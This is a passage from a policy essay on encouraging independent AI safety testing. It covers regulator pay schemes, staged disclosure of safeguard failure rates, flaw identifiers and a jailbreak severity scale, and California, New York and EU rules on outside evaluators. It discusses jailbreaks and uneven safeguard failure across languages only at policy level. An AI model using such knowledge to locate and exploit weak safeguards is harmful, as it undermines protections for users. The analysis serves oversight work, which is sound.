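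Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they are found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With the same numbers, the thorough regulator is paid 10 and keeps 8 after its costs. The lax regulator misses four-fifths of its unsafe companies. If all these misses are discovered, it earns only 2, so being thorough is now more profitable.

This solution depends on someone discovering the failures that regulators miss. In the example, the thorough regulator stays ahead only if more than a quarter of them are discovered. Independent researchers could find some of them, so auditing may still need outside testing even if it partly replaces it. The result comes from a theoretical model, and applying it would require the government to decide which failures an auditor should have caught. The model also assumes that the government pays the auditors, while today's evaluators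 mostly depend on developers or donors. Much like the regulators in the first scheme, independent researchers are usually rewarded for finding a failure.

### Publishing the problem before the details

Disclosure can also happen in stages, starting with the least dangerous information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) studies systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Companies often keep how these systems work secret, arguing that competitors would copy them or applicants would game them. Cofone and Strandburg think these concerns are sometimes genuine, but that companies can also use them to hide bias or poor work.

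One proposal would have companies disclose error rates first, since these reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. If a lender's system wrongly rejected 5% of qualified applicants in one group and 20% in another, the gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The company could rebut that presumption with a good explanation. Otherwise it would have to disclose more, perhaps only to a regulator or a court.

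A similar rule for AI safety might require developers to publish how often their safeguards fail in each language. If the rate were 1% in English and 12% in another language, an independent researcher would know where to look, which would raise *p*, her chance of finding something new. The figures wouldn't show her how to make the safeguards fail, so *c*, the cost of the search, would fall only a little. If only a regulator received the results of the next stage, she would learn nothing more. A developer might also stop measuring failure rates by language to avoid triggering an inquiry, so the rule would have to require measurement as well as publication.

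Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose giving each safety flaw a public identifier when the developer fixes it, as software companies already do for security flaws, and listing the identifiers in the system card. Bounty hunters could use the list to avoid flaws that are already known. Independent researchers could test whether a fix holds if they had enough detail to recreate the original flaw. The list would not help users deal with unfixed flaws.

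Another arrangement is to keep the method secret but still rate how serious the failure is. Anthropic has drafted a five-step severity scale, for use between developers and governments, for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. One of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on that component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but a researcher who keeps quiet may see her finding rated as less severe than if she had published it. If journals, employers or bounty programmes used the rating to judge her work, they would penalise her for caution. They could avoid this by leaving that component out when they assess her work.

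### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law doesn't require an outside audit. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

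Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents, but the summaries may be too general to help testers choose which model to examine.

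SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A researcher who disproves a published claim might therefore have evidence of a violation, which can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The possible penalty makes her finding more valuable, and it also gives developers a reason to make vaguer claims, which are harder to disprove.

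From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither the Act nor California's SB 53 gives outside testers a safe harbour. The California law lets members of the public report critical incidents and protects certain employees who raise concerns, but a researcher who reports an incident could still lose the account she used to find it.

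Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would have had a strong incentive to pass the certifier's tests and little reason to welcome testing by anyone else. An outside finding that cast doubt on a certificate would have been more useful to injured people and their lawyers.

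The EU comes closest to protecting independent testers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter normally requires developers of the most advanced models to use independent outside evaluators before release. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

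After release, developers that follow the code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless exceptional circumstances require a longer delay, for example because the findings would themselves increase a serious risk.

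Thirty business days is a much shorter wait than the usual 90 days for a researcher who has a month to test a model that may be current for only four months. But the protection seems to be meant for evaluators the developer has accepted, so it may not cover someone using an ordinary account. It also applies only if the developer has signed the safety chapter, which Meta declined to do in 2025.
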